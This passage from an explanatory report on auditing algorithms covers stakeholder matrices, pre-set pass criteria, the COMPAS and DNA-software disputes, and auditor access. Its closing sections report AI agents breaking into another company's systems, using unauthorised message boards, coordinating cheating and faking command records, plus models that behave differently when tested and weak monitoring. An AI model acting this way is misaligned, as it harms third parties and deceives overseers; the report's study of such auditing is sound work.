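An auditor could think of the second test without speaking to any applicants. Someone who has missed the rent is more likely to suggest the remedy for late payments, because that remedy makes false flags less harmful without making the model more accurate.

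### The relevancy matrix

*The algorithm audit* (Brown, Davidovic and Hasan, 2021) proposes a table that relates stakeholders' interests to measured properties of the system. The table helps auditors decide which poor results matter, and to whom.

Auditors first establish the audit's purpose and how people use the system. They then list every stakeholder's interests, such as privacy or fair treatment. Separately, they score the system on 13 properties, which Brown and colleagues call metrics. These cover bias, effectiveness, transparency, direct impacts, and security and access.

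The auditors then ask, for each pair, how much a poor score on this property could threaten this interest. Brown and colleagues illustrate the answers with an imaginary program that grades students' essays:

| Student's interest | Societal bias | Transparency of data use and collection |
|---|---|---|
| **Privacy** | Low relevance | High relevance |
| **Non-discrimination** | High relevance | Medium relevance |

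Transparency has medium relevance to discrimination because the vendor might use students' essays to update the program, which could compound a bias.

The result for each pair is a property score followed by a relevance score. If the school tells students almost nothing about what happens to their essays, the result for privacy is "low, high", meaning poor performance on something that matters a lot. A regulator would look for "low, high" results among the interests it has the power to protect, while a company managing its risks would have to explain every such result.

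Brown and colleagues want auditors to judge relevance without looking at the system's scores. One team can then judge relevance while another scores the system, and nobody can dismiss privacy as unimportant because the system scored badly on it.

They call their proposal a sketch, and it still needs agreed rules for scoring. Two of the properties, potential for abuse and infringement of legal rights, don't fit the table neatly because auditors can't assess them without considering stakeholders' interests. A team could also fill in the whole table without meeting any students, which is a bigger weakness at this stage of an audit. The table works best after the interviews for an ethical matrix, which can supply the list of interests.

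### How many auditors involve affected people

Costanza-Chock and colleagues carried out a field scan of who does audits and how. They listed 438 people and 189 organisations, interviewed ten leaders in the field and sent a questionnaire to contacts at all the organisations. They received 152 responses, 56 of them from people who had taken part in an audit.

Of the 46 auditors who answered the relevant question, 19 (41%) said it was critical to involve the people most at risk of harm. Only two (4%) linked to documents showing that they had done so.

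Costanza-Chock and colleagues conclude that auditors rarely follow this principle. They may be right, but the 4% figure does not measure how often auditors follow it. Only seven auditors linked to documentation of their methods, and several said that confidentiality agreements prevented them from doing so. The scan also focused on professional auditors and did not systematically include community-based ones. Some auditors may have wanted to involve people but been unable to, since 15 of 43 said they needed better access to people who had dealt with the system or would in the future.

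Costanza-Chock and colleagues make six recommendations based on the scan. One is that regulators should make sure audits include the people most likely to be harmed, and that organisations should write this into their internal policies. It also includes investing in audits led by communities. The other five are to require independent audits, tell people when an algorithm is judging them, disclose key findings, set up reporting of real-world harm, and evaluate and perhaps accredit auditors. The researchers acknowledge that involving affected people and accrediting auditors were more controversial among practitioners than the rest.

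### What users and affected groups have found

Twitter users found a problem with the site's image cropping that experts had missed. A student posted pictures on Twitter to illustrate another problem, and the previews repeatedly showed only the white faces. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (2021) recounts that Twitter had already conducted an internal bias audit. The company later released the code and offered cash prizes for demonstrating bias in it. *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023) reports that other audits by users have led large technology companies to change or stop using algorithms.

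In these cases users came across the problem themselves. In more recent studies, researchers recruit people to look for problems, but usually don't have experts audit the same system for comparison. These studies show that users can find real problems, but not how many of these an expert would have missed.

In *WeAudit* (2025), 45 students at a US university spent 40 minutes each testing an image generator and submitted 164 reports. One student saw nothing wrong with the pictures of "Pakistani people" until comparing them with pictures of "Indian people", which were of noticeably better quality. About three-quarters of the reports involved a comparison like this. Ten people who evaluate generative AI in industry reviewed the reports and found them useful for reducing harm. But most of the tags the students used to describe affected groups were familiar ones, with race and gender accounting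 for 69%.

Rezk and colleagues ran three workshops in Glasgow, in which 21 people tried two ranking programs on Wikipedia articles. For the search "famous doctor", the more sophisticated program got a perfect score on a standard measure of whether the most relevant results come first. Participants asked whether the doctors were all dead and all men, which that measure doesn't assess.

The same participants at first missed a planted fault. The researchers had added the words "relevant", "true" and "Tylenol" to the entry for one biography, which lifted it from 17th place into the top five results for "Tylenol", a painkiller. Participants accepted the ranking until the facilitators had prompted them several times to look more closely. They had already seen the program do well and had come to trust it. Auditors therefore still need technical tests for manipulation, even if they recruit many users.

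Members of an affected group may also notice what a system leaves out. Zhao, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Knowledge Counts?*, held workshops with 22 public-school educators in Hawai'i. The paper opens with ChatGPT's account of Captain Cook, which mentioned his welcome, rising tensions and his death, but left out his attempt to kidnap a ruling chief and the deadly diseases his crew brought. Checking each sentence for accuracy could miss these omissions. The educators wanted auditing tools that would show whose account an answer reflected and trace the "genealogy" (an important idea in Hawaiian culture) of its sources. They were designing tools rather than auditing a product, so the study doesn't show how well the tools would work.

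*Queering the Audits* (Pranav, Valentine and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop for 16 queer people at an AI conference. Four groups each had half an hour to examine one type of system. The group on content moderation asked who had defined "sexually explicit" and whose norms the definition reflected. The group on therapy chatbots worried that the chatbots would replace professional care, but recognised that one might be the safer choice for a young person in an unsupportive home. Pranav and colleagues acknowledge that, without a comparison, they can't show that the workshop found harms a technical audit would miss. The groups didn't examine named products, so the exercise was closer to preparing for an audit than to carrying one out.

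### Cost, representation, pay and influence

Working with affected people adds to the cost of an audit, which auditors in the 2022 survey ranked as one of their two biggest barriers. The Uber audit took two years. But finding harms can be much cheaper. Rezk and colleagues paid each participant £40, or £840 in total, not counting staff time. An auditor with a small budget could hold a few workshops before testing and save longer collaborations for the most serious risks.

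The participants in these studies were not typical of the people affected. *WeAudit* used students, partly to avoid burdening marginalised communities with an untried tool. Everyone in the workshop run by Pranav and colleagues had a technical or policy background in AI. Rezk and colleagues chose their participants for balance, yet 17 of the 21 were under 35. One person's experience is enough to justify testing for a harm, but auditors need a representative sample to estimate how common it is.

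Voting on reports can also screen out harms that most voters don't recognize. *WeAudit* asked 84 online workers whether they could understand why each reported image might be harmful. In a few cases most of them could not, although everyone on the research team could. The researchers suspect that these reports came from members of groups with few members among the voters. A low vote should therefore lead to a conversation with the person who made the report rather than automatic rejection.

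Deciding how to pay participants is difficult. The students in *WeAudit* tried about five sets of prompts for every report they submitted, and some who submitted few reports produced especially valuable ones. Paying per report would leave much of this work unpaid, while paying for time might reward people who only pretend to search. One industry practitioner suggested bonuses for exploring neglected topics. Paying for time and adding such bonuses seems reasonable, since missing a harm is worse than paying a few idle participants.

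The most serious objection is that participation may change nothing. An internal auditor at a social media company told Costanza-Chock and colleagues about workshops with plenty of sticky notes and perhaps a few product tweaks, but had never seen any of it change a model, its code or its data. In Detroit, campaigners spent years opposing police use of facial recognition, and the city renewed the contract anyway. A 2021 ordinance then required a public hearing and a council vote before the police adopted new surveillance technology, except in "exigent circumstances", which the police define. One campaigner, Tawana Petty, described herself as "beyond exhausted".

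Pandey and Saxena describe a "legibility trap", in which institutions record input that fits their forms, such as attendance and comments, and filter out the input that would constrain them most, such as a demand not to use the system at all. They chose their three cases to illustrate the idea, so the cases can't show how common the trap is.

Amsterdam may be a counterexample. According to Openresearch Amsterdam, the city's research platform, citizens played a crucial role while the city was developing Smart Check. The council later backed a decision to stop it, but councillors had also seen the pilot's results, so participation may not have been the reason. Auditors can at least make inaction visible by publishing each objection, including objections to having the system at all, with the organisation's answer.

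### Who chose the goal, and who can contest the results?

People affected by a system may object to its purpose, and an audit of its error rates does not address that objection. The ethical review of Allegheny County's tool covered how accurately the tool predicted risk, but not whether signs of poverty should count towards a family's score.

Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, argue that every consequential audit should answer four questions:

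- Who defined the problem, and what alternatives did they consider?
- Who controls the data, the model and the contracts?
- Who receives the benefits, and who bears the errors?
- Who can contest a decision and get it corrected?

Ragnedda and Ruiu's main example is the health-care algorithm that predicted costs instead of medical need. A closer measure of need would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. When auditors certify such a system, they can give a political choice the authority of a technical finding, which Ragnedda and Ruiu call "bias laundering".

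The same questions apply to a welfare-fraud score. A city could use similar data to look for people who are entitled to more than they claim. If it looks only for suspicious applications, the auditors should report who made that choice and why.

In the health-care example, researchers found the problem by comparing patients' risk scores with how ill they were, so participation isn't the only way to discover a bad goal. Naming whoever chose a goal also doesn't give anyone else the power to change it. Ragnedda and Ruiu want affected communities to be able to influence a system's objectives before anyone deploys it. An auditor can recommend that influence but can't grant it.

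Auditors can answer the fourth question directly. In the invented city, they could follow a sample of applicants who disputed a flag and record how many reached an official with the authority to overrule it, how long that took and how many decisions changed. If hardly anyone appealed, the auditors should ask applicants whether they knew they could appeal.

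## Setting pass and fail criteria before testing

Auditors should write down what would count as a failure before they see any results. Once they know that the invented hiring tool has an impact ratio of 0.60, they can easily find reasons to accept it, such as that the group was small or that human recruiters would have done worse. These may be good reasons, but readers can't tell whether the auditors would have accepted 0.60 beforehand.

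Each criterion must also be one that the system could fail. No result could contradict "the tool treats applicants appropriately", for example, so meeting that criterion proves nothing. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) argue that each criterion should be a condition that auditors can verify or observe, and on which they can reach an unambiguous opinion. Auditors must also be able to get the evidence, such as records of which applicants were qualified.

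### Rewriting "high accuracy"

Suppose a city council requires its applicant-scoring tool to have "high accuracy". The council hasn't set a threshold, and accuracy may be the wrong measure. If 100 of 1,000 applicants meet the advertised requirements, a tool that rejects everyone is 90% accurate.

The council's real worry is that the tool rejects qualified people. A testable criterion could read:

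> Version 3.2 must have marked as unsuitable no more than 10% of the people it scored for clerical jobs in 2026 who met the advertised requirements. The same limit applies separately to women, disabled people and people aged 55 and over. If it exceeds any of these limits, recruiters will stop using its scores until a re-audit shows that a repaired version meets them all.

This wording gives a measure (the share of qualified people marked as unsuitable), a threshold (10%), a population (people scored for clerical jobs in 2026, and three groups within it) and a consequence (recruiters stop using the scores). It leaves out people who gave up halfway through the application, because the tool never scored them, so they need a separate criterion.

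The council still has to settle some details before testing. Someone who can't see the tool's scores should decide who was qualified. The council should also decide what happens if there is too little data to tell whether a group's rate is above 10%. If an unclear result counts as a pass, the council has a reason to collect less data.

The 10% threshold is a judgement, and the council should record who made it and why. One defensible reason would be that recruiters working without the tool wrongly reject about 10% of qualified applicants.

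### A DNA standard that weak tests could meet

Jin and colleagues' study of DNA-matching software shows what can happen when a standard doesn't require such criteria. Forensic laboratories use this software on samples that may contain several people's DNA. It calculates a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the DNA evidence if the suspect contributed to the sample, divided by its probability if the suspect did not. A ratio well above 1 is evidence that the suspect contributed, and one well below 1 is evidence that they didn't. An analyst first has to estimate how many people contributed, and that estimate can change the ratio considerably.

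Before using probabilistic genotyping software on real cases, a laboratory has to test it. The AAFS Standards Board's *Standard for Validation of Probabilistic Genotyping Systems* (2020), known as ASB 018, sets requirements for these tests. In 2023 a federal judge counted compliance with the standard in favour of admitting one program's results. Cybergenetics has published a paragraph-by-paragraph account of how its program, TrueAllele, complies.

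Jin and colleagues analysed five test reports totalling more than 280 pages. Two came from New York City's medical examiner and one each from laboratories in Colorado, Palm Beach and Maryland. All five covered versions of STRmix, a rival to TrueAllele. STRmix's makers say 91 US laboratories use it.

The researchers listed the standard's relevant mandatory provisions (its "shall" statements) and read each ambiguous one as permissively as possible. They then searched each report for a passage that could satisfy each provision. All five reports could pass as compliant. They also used the standard's text and an accompanying factsheet to work out what the standard was meant to achieve, and found that the reports repeatedly fell short of it.

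None of the four laboratories clearly stated in advance what error rates it would accept. In Maryland's tests, the software wrongly linked up to 1.3% of non-contributors to a sample and missed up to 16% of true contributors. The laboratory concluded that the software had performed "as expected", but a prosecutor and a defence lawyer might well disagree about whether those rates are acceptable. All four laboratories expected the software to "reliably resolve" a true contributor's DNA profile, but none explained whether that meant a likelihood ratio above 1, above 1,000 or something else.

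The standard uses the phrase "predetermined specifications" only in its definition of validation. It requires laboratories to "address" accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and precision, which they can do without setting a threshold.

When Palm Beach and Maryland measured the software's errors, they gave it the true number of contributors, which nobody knows in a real case. New York's 2021 tests used estimates. These were too low for 25 of the 40 five-person samples, and the software missed true contributors in several of these samples.

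ASB 018 allows this because it covers accuracy and users' inputs in separate requirements. A laboratory can measure errors with perfect inputs, then change the inputs in another experiment and record only whether the likelihood ratio rises or falls. The standard also defines the "system" as software, or software and hardware, which leaves out the analyst.

New York's 2016 report described false positives as "not a failure of STRmix", and its 2021 report called false positives and false negatives "not unexpected". Some false positives are predictable because relatives share DNA, but they can still implicate an innocent person. The standard does not require a laboratory to label a result acceptable or unacceptable.

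No laboratory used the errors it found to rule out any type of DNA sample. Some treated likelihood ratios within a certain range, such as 0.001 to 1,000, as inconclusive, but a false match with a much higher ratio could still reach a jury. Colorado advised analysts to "exhibit caution", and New York claimed, without testing it, that trained analysts would notice certain errors. The standard calls for testing to reveal the software's "limitations" but doesn't define the word or require laboratories to list any.

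Maryland used one four-person sample to check whether repeated runs gave similar answers, while New York's 2021 tests used eight samples with two to five contributors. The AAFS Standards Board deliberately set no minimum and asked only for "sufficient studies". Three of the reports describe no specific tests on mixtures of relatives' DNA, although laboratories often encounter them. The standard requires samples that represent the laboratory's intended casework, but the laboratory doesn't have to state what that casework is.

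The reports also omit details that outsiders would need to check them, such as the exact likelihood ratios for people who had not contributed. The standard recommends but doesn't require documentation that lets others reproduce the tests.

The table compares some of the standard's wording with the minimum that could satisfy it under the researchers' permissive reading. The last column gives suggested wording for requirements that a laboratory could fail to meet.

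| Wording in ASB 018 | Least that could satisfy it | A stricter version |
|---|---|---|
| "shall address" accuracy and three other properties | A passage on each property | State the highest acceptable error rates for each sample type before testing |
| "shall include evaluating user input parameters" | One experiment that changes an input | Measure error rates using the laboratory's own analysts' estimates |
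| "shall perform sufficient studies" | Two samples that differ in some relevant way | State and justify a minimum number of samples of each type |
| "to demonstrate the potential limitations" | A claim that the samples suited the intended use | List the sample types on which the laboratory will not use the software |

Three of the five reports are older than ASB 018, and only Maryland's report claims compliance with it. This makes it unfair to blame the other laboratories for ignoring the standard, but it also suggests that a laboratory could comply without changing its existing practices. During drafting, one commenter complained to the AAFS Standards Board (2018) that the standard would not be retroactive. The final text only advises laboratories to review their earlier tests.

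The study's five reports on one product can't represent all laboratories, and Jin and colleagues estimate that around 100 such reports exist for STRmix alone. The five resemble each other partly because laboratories used a template from STRmix's developers. A real assessor might read the requirements more strictly than the researchers did. Their checklist also omits a clause that requires laboratories to derive their interpretation protocols from these tests, and a strict assessor might take that clause to imply limits on use. Two of the five researchers often testify as expert witnesses in cases that involve such software, so they know the field well but are not detached from it. The study shows what the standard permits but doesn't measure how often STRmix is wrong in real cases.

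### How the choice of criterion decided the COMPAS dispute

Even a precise criterion can be controversial. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) recounts a dispute over COMPAS, a tool used in the US criminal justice system to predict whether someone will reoffend. The newsroom ProPublica argued that the tool's false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders it flagged as high-risk, was higher for Black defendants. The developer, Northpointe, replied that COMPAS was calibrated, meaning that a given score corresponded to the same chance of reoffending in each racial group.

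Both sides could be right about the same data. The reason is easier to see if we replace calibration with a simpler, related measure, the positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of flagged people who go on to reoffend. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders whom the tool fails to flag, and the base rate (*p*) is the share of the whole group who reoffend.

In a group of *N* people, *pN* reoffend, and the tool correctly flags *pN* × (1 − FNR) of them. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones. Multiplying these gives the number of false positives. Dividing that by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who don't reoffend gives the false positive rate (FPR):

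FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same positive predictive value and false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless every flag is correct. The figures below are invented and do not come from COMPAS.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People scored | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Reoffended | 600 | 480 |
| Flagged and reoffended | 390 | 312 |
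| Flagged but did not reoffend | 260 | 208 |
| **Base rate** | 50% | 40% |
| **PPV** | 60% | 60% |
| **FNR** | 35% | 35% |
| **FPR** | 43% | 29% |

In both groups, 60% of flagged people reoffend, so the tool's positive predictive values are equal. But someone in Group A who would not reoffend has a 43% chance of being flagged, compared with 29% in Group B. The tool would therefore pass an audit that requires equal positive predictive values but fail one that requires equal false positive rates.

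Repairing the tool by lowering Group A's false positive rate to 29% would require a trade-off. If the PPV stayed the same, the tool would miss about 57% of Group A's reoffenders instead of 35%. If it still missed 35%, its PPV for Group A would have to rise to about 69%, and a flag would then indicate a different likelihood of reoffending in each group.

Neither positive predictive value (PPV) nor the false positive rate is the right criterion for every purpose. PPV matters to a judge who wants to know how likely a flagged person is to reoffend, while the false positive rate matters more to people who would not have reoffended and could lose their freedom. Auditors should choose a criterion before testing, explain whose interests led to the choice, and report the other measure too. They should also question the base rates, because records usually show rearrests, which depend partly on where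 the police look.

### The four-fifths rule

Many auditors use an existing criterion, the four-fifths rule, from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which US federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under the rule, an impact ratio below 0.80 generally counts as evidence of "adverse impact". The hypothetical hiring tool's ratio of 0.60 is below that threshold.

That result would not prove that the employer broke the law. Under Title VII, the main US law against discrimination at work, a claimant must show that a particular hiring practice causes a disparate impact, meaning that it disadvantages a protected group, whether or not the employer intended it to. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary for the business. A tool could therefore be lawful with a ratio of 0.60 or unlawful with a ratio of 0.85.

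The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, couldn't have made the rule legally binding by itself. The EEOC (2026) acknowledges that under Title VII it can make binding rules only on procedure, recordkeeping and reporting.

The guidelines may not last. According to Employment Law Report's *U.S. Department of Justice “Declares” EEOC’s Disparate-Impact Framework Unconstitutional*, the Justice Department issued an opinion against them on 9 June 2026. It argues that the guidelines pressured employers into racial discrimination, because employers could be liable for unequal outcomes whatever their likely intent. The department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which wrote the opinion, also wants claimants to prove that the practice itself, rather than some outside factor, caused the disparity.

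National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that the EEOC planned to issue a final rule in November 2026 rescinding its interpretive guidelines, effective January 2027. Rescinding them would not repeal Title VII, and workers and state agencies could still bring disparate-impact claims. But employers would lose an official method for showing that a hiring test is justified. An auditor who cites the four-fifths rule should check whether the guidelines are still in force and, either way, explain why a threshold of 0.80 suits the system under audit.

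*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) argues that fixed thresholds also raise false alarms in small groups and miss real disparities in large ones.

Another problem is that the ratio compares successes rather than rejections. Suppose a tool rejects 2% of one group and 10% of another. The selection rates are 98% and 90%, so the impact ratio is 0.92 and the tool passes comfortably, although the second group is five times as likely to be rejected. For decisions where most people succeed, such as routine benefit renewals, auditors should also set a limit on the rejection rates.

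### Audits modelled on financial auditing

Financial auditors check a company's accounts against accepted standards so that investors and lenders can rely on them. Lam and colleagues propose a similar "criterion audit" for algorithms, in which an independent auditor determines whether a system meets the requirements of a law or other agreed framework. The system has to satisfy every criterion, so high accuracy can't make up for failing a bias test.

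A criterion audit checks only for compliance with a framework whose criteria are standardised and public. The auditors have recognised training and accreditation, and they disclose at least part of the result. Readers can then see what a "pass" means and compare one audit with another.

Auditors can test the system themselves or check evidence that the audited organisation submits. Lam and colleagues' procedure uses the second approach. Auditors first learn how the system works, then review the organisation's documents against each criterion and verify that the evidence is genuine, for example by watching staff repeat a calculation. This is efficient for organisations that already have in-house auditors. Lam and colleagues also argue that auditors who run the tests themselves may struggle to judge their own work impartially.

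However, a biased tool can pass an audit that only checks documents. If a criterion requires the council to have tested its hiring tool for age bias, the council could meet it by submitting a careful test that shows the tool rejects most qualified applicants over 55. A criterion audit therefore needs limits on the results as well as requirements about the process. Lam and colleagues all worked for BABL AI, a company that carries out such audits, including under New York City's hiring law, so their proposal draws on practical experience, but they also have a commercial interest in it.

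Financial auditing also depends on detailed rules that took a long time to develop. ASB 018 was public and formally approved, but auditors who followed it faithfully could still have passed all five DNA reports.

### Strict standards and professional judgement

Laboratories had a reasonable case for some freedom under ASB 018. They handle different samples with different equipment, and a laboratory that never analyses five-person mixtures shouldn't have to test them. A fixed national threshold might also be too lenient for one use and impossible to meet in another. Lam and colleagues acknowledge that even in a criterion audit, auditors need the expertise to judge whether the evidence is good enough.

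But much of what went wrong in the DNA reports had little to do with local conditions. Jin and colleagues point out that a standard can require every laboratory to define acceptable performance without dictating the definition. It can also require each laboratory to state which samples it plans to analyse without requiring them all to analyse the same ones.

For most audits, the right compromise seems to be a standard that requires a measure, a threshold, a population and a consequence to be written down before testing, and lets the auditors fill in the details for each system. The case for the standard to set the threshold too is stronger where an error could make someone lose their liberty or their children, because a laboratory or agency that wants to use the software has an interest in choosing a lenient one. Jin and colleagues recommend involving people beyond the standard's users, such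 as defence lawyers, who have good reason to look for weaknesses.

Some fields aren't ready for fixed thresholds. Vadlamani and colleagues observe that fairness has measurable definitions that auditors can adopt, while work on AI safety often relies on recognising unsafe behaviour on sight. Auditors can still make such judgements harder to skew. Before testing a chatbot, for example, they could write examples of acceptable and unacceptable answers, then have two reviewers rate its answers separately. If the reviewers often disagree, the criterion isn't yet clear enough to support a verdict.

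Auditors sometimes have to change a criterion after testing has begun. The council's auditors might find that most applicants left the question about disability blank, so they could not check a separate limit for disabled people. They should record what they changed, when, why, and whether they had already seen any results. If they can still calculate the result under the original criterion, they should publish that as well.

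## Getting access and staying independent

Auditors need evidence to apply a criterion, and the audited organisation usually holds that evidence, which gives it some control over the result. Auditors therefore have to negotiate for access without giving up the freedom to choose their tests and publish their findings.

### Matching access to the question

Auditors should ask for the kinds of access their questions require, and be able to explain why they need each one. The table uses the council's applicant-scoring tool as an example.

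| Access | A question it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Does the tool score two matched résumés differently? | Whether real applicants resemble the test résumés |
| Decision records | How often did the tool reject qualified people in 2026? | Why it rejected them |
| Documents | What did the vendor test before launch? | Whether the vendor tested it well |
| Staff interviews | Why do recruiters overrule the scores? | How often they do it |
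| Model internals | Which details of a résumé lower its score? | What recruiters do with the score |
| Computing power | Do the results hold across thousands of queries or a million records? | Anything the queries and records don't cover |

In the Barcelona audit, for example, the auditors had plenty of decision records but could not see how the recruitment platform ranked people. They could therefore measure differences between men and women but not explain them.

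Companies have reasons to refuse auditors access. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) explain in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that access can expose trade secrets and personal information. Even ordinary queries can let outsiders extract training data or copy a model's abilities. Auditors can partly address these risks by restricting who sees sensitive information. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates the most capable AI models, sorts information into six confidentiality levels. At the strictest levels, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

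### How much difference access makes

Goyal and colleagues also measured what auditors gain from more access, more queries and more computing power. In each experiment, the auditor was a small neural network called a probe. The researchers trained it on examples with known answers, then tested it on new ones. They used the probe's size to represent computing power. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's final answer. At higher levels it also received the raw score behind the answer, and then the model's hidden layers, the intermediate stages of its calculation.

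The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data and deliberately made some fairer than others. The probe estimated each classifier's gap from its outputs on between 4 and 100 queries. More queries cut the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points, as long as the probe was fairly large. A larger probe cut it by 2 to 10 points, and more access cut it by only 1 to 3.

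This result makes sense because a fairness gap is a property of the outputs, so auditors mainly need enough outputs to measure it. If a tool selects about half of each group, the measured gap is typically off by about 10 percentage points by chance with 50 queries per group, and by about 1 point with 5,000.

In the second task, the probe had to detect when a developer answered a query with the model's response to a different input. The researchers trained another 1,500 classifiers. To make each false answer look plausible, they used the response to the most similar input that got the opposite prediction with about the same confidence.

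They scored the probe by its AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen manipulated answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

When the probe was given only predictions, its AUROC stayed at about 0.50 regardless of its size or the number of queries. On average, the raw score added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, the one nearest the input added 0.05, and the middle layer added almost nothing. Full access brought the average to only about 0.69, which is far too unreliable to justify accusing a developer over a single answer. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, and a larger probe rarely helped.

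The third task was to detect lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers used a public set of transcripts in which the models had instructions either to answer truthfully or to deceive. The probe received the question and the reply but not those instructions.

| What the probe had | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 3,000 transcripts, no hidden layers | 0.90 |
| 100 transcripts, one hidden layer | 0.92 |
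| 3,000 transcripts, one hidden layer | 0.98 |

The first hidden layer, the one nearest the output, added 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. So an auditor might get most of the benefit from a small part of the model, which a company may be more willing to reveal.

However, the probes did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of lie, such as a model falsely denying that it knows something when a user reveals a harmful purpose. With the most data and full access, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind of lie it fell to about chance for two of the models, and access to hidden layers made the results worse. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probes had partly learned to recognise the instruction to deceive. An auditor who buys a "lie detector" should therefore ask which kinds of lie its makers tested it on.

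Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is insufficient for rigorous audits. Goyal and colleagues cite this argument, along with an experiment in which a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered the model's hidden objective, while a team that could only send queries did not. Goyal and colleagues' own results support the argument on manipulation and lies.

The fairness result is only an apparent exception, because every answer in that experiment was genuine. An auditor who measures a fairness gap through a company's own interface has to check that the company is returning the system's real answers. If the auditor can do that, extra queries are a reasonable substitute for access to the model's internals. In the manipulation task, however, no number of queries compensated for seeing only predictions.

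These experiments are better evidence about which resource matters than about how well a real audit would perform. The first two used tiny classifiers with five input features, and the third used benchmark transcripts. The researchers also had the right answers when they trained their probes, which auditors usually don't have. Some results are the best of 64 runs, so they overstate how well the probes typically perform. On the other hand, a better auditing method might achieve more with the same access.

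### Checking evidence that the organisation supplies

An organisation can mislead auditors without forging anything. It can choose records from a good month, give the auditors a newer version of the system than its customers have, or let them interview only its most careful staff. It can also mislead them by accident, if nobody knows where all the records are. Some AI models can recognise that they are being tested, and if they then behave differently, the results may mislead the organisation too.

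The best defence against deception is to get the same fact from two sources. The council's auditors could choose their own sample of applications and compare the number of records with the number of applications the council reported at the time. They could also resubmit some of the applications through an ordinary applicant's account and compare the scores. A mismatch wouldn't prove deception, since the vendor might have updated the tool, but the council or the vendor should have to explain it.

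Asking for complete records can reveal gaps in them before auditors start reading. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 test transcripts for cases where the company's Claude models had broken into real computer systems. The search found three. While assembling transcripts to share with METR, staff noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case.

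### The investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to analyse the incident. According to Goyal and colleagues, the incident did not trigger California's reporting requirements for AI developers, and theirs was the only external investigation. The investigators therefore depended heavily on what OpenAI would agree to.

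Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) set out the terms of their investigation in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. The original plan was a single two-day visit, but OpenAI invited them back twice after they raised questions about the data.

The two sides agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they tried to conceal their actions. OpenAI had requested one of them, whether the design of the test contributed to the agents' behaviour. The questions covered what had happened, and the agreement set no criteria for judging OpenAI's conduct. The investigators were not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, or the company's own investigation and planned repairs.

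OpenAI also set the period the investigation covered, from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the data came from 7 July or later. The company has said that agents used unauthorised message boards during training from May, and that they continued to compromise its own systems after 13 July. Both were out of scope, so the investigation couldn't show whether the attack was part of a longer pattern.

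METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the data. The investigators were still contracted auditors because they worked under an agreement with the company.

On the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. On the third they received 1,196, selected by a simpler search for agents that had used the main message board. From the larger set they learned that "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages was the name of an agent, usually one that had organised much of the cheating. Until then they had made the basic mistake of thinking it was a stage of a project.

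Wijk and colleagues checked whether the new set was complete by picking 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. About 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 had joined the attack.

The agents had tampered with some of the evidence. In more than 7% of the transcripts, an agent had faked the record of a command it ran. The investigators found only small, obvious fakes, but they couldn't rule out more convincing ones.

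The investigators also couldn't query the main model, which OpenAI said it had deactivated. Because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words), they left much of the reading to another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. It made mistakes that they didn't notice for some time, and they acknowledge that it could have misled them deliberately. Auditors who need AI to read the evidence should use another company's model where they can, at least to check a sample.

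OpenAI agreed in advance that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. It allowed them to quote only 30 passages of the agents' reasoning, although their private report had contained over 100.

The published report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted no information important to the conclusions. METR used a similar statement in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

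Such a statement lets readers learn whether the missing text matters without learning what it was. But they have to trust the investigators' judgement of what is important, and the statement can't cover evidence the company never showed the investigators.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Reviewers who see confidential material can also learn that the public version of a document is too reassuring. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence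 suggested.

Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. It did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues report that they changed none of their conclusions before publication. However, they relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge whether its evidence supported its conclusions but couldn't check that evidence against the underlying records.

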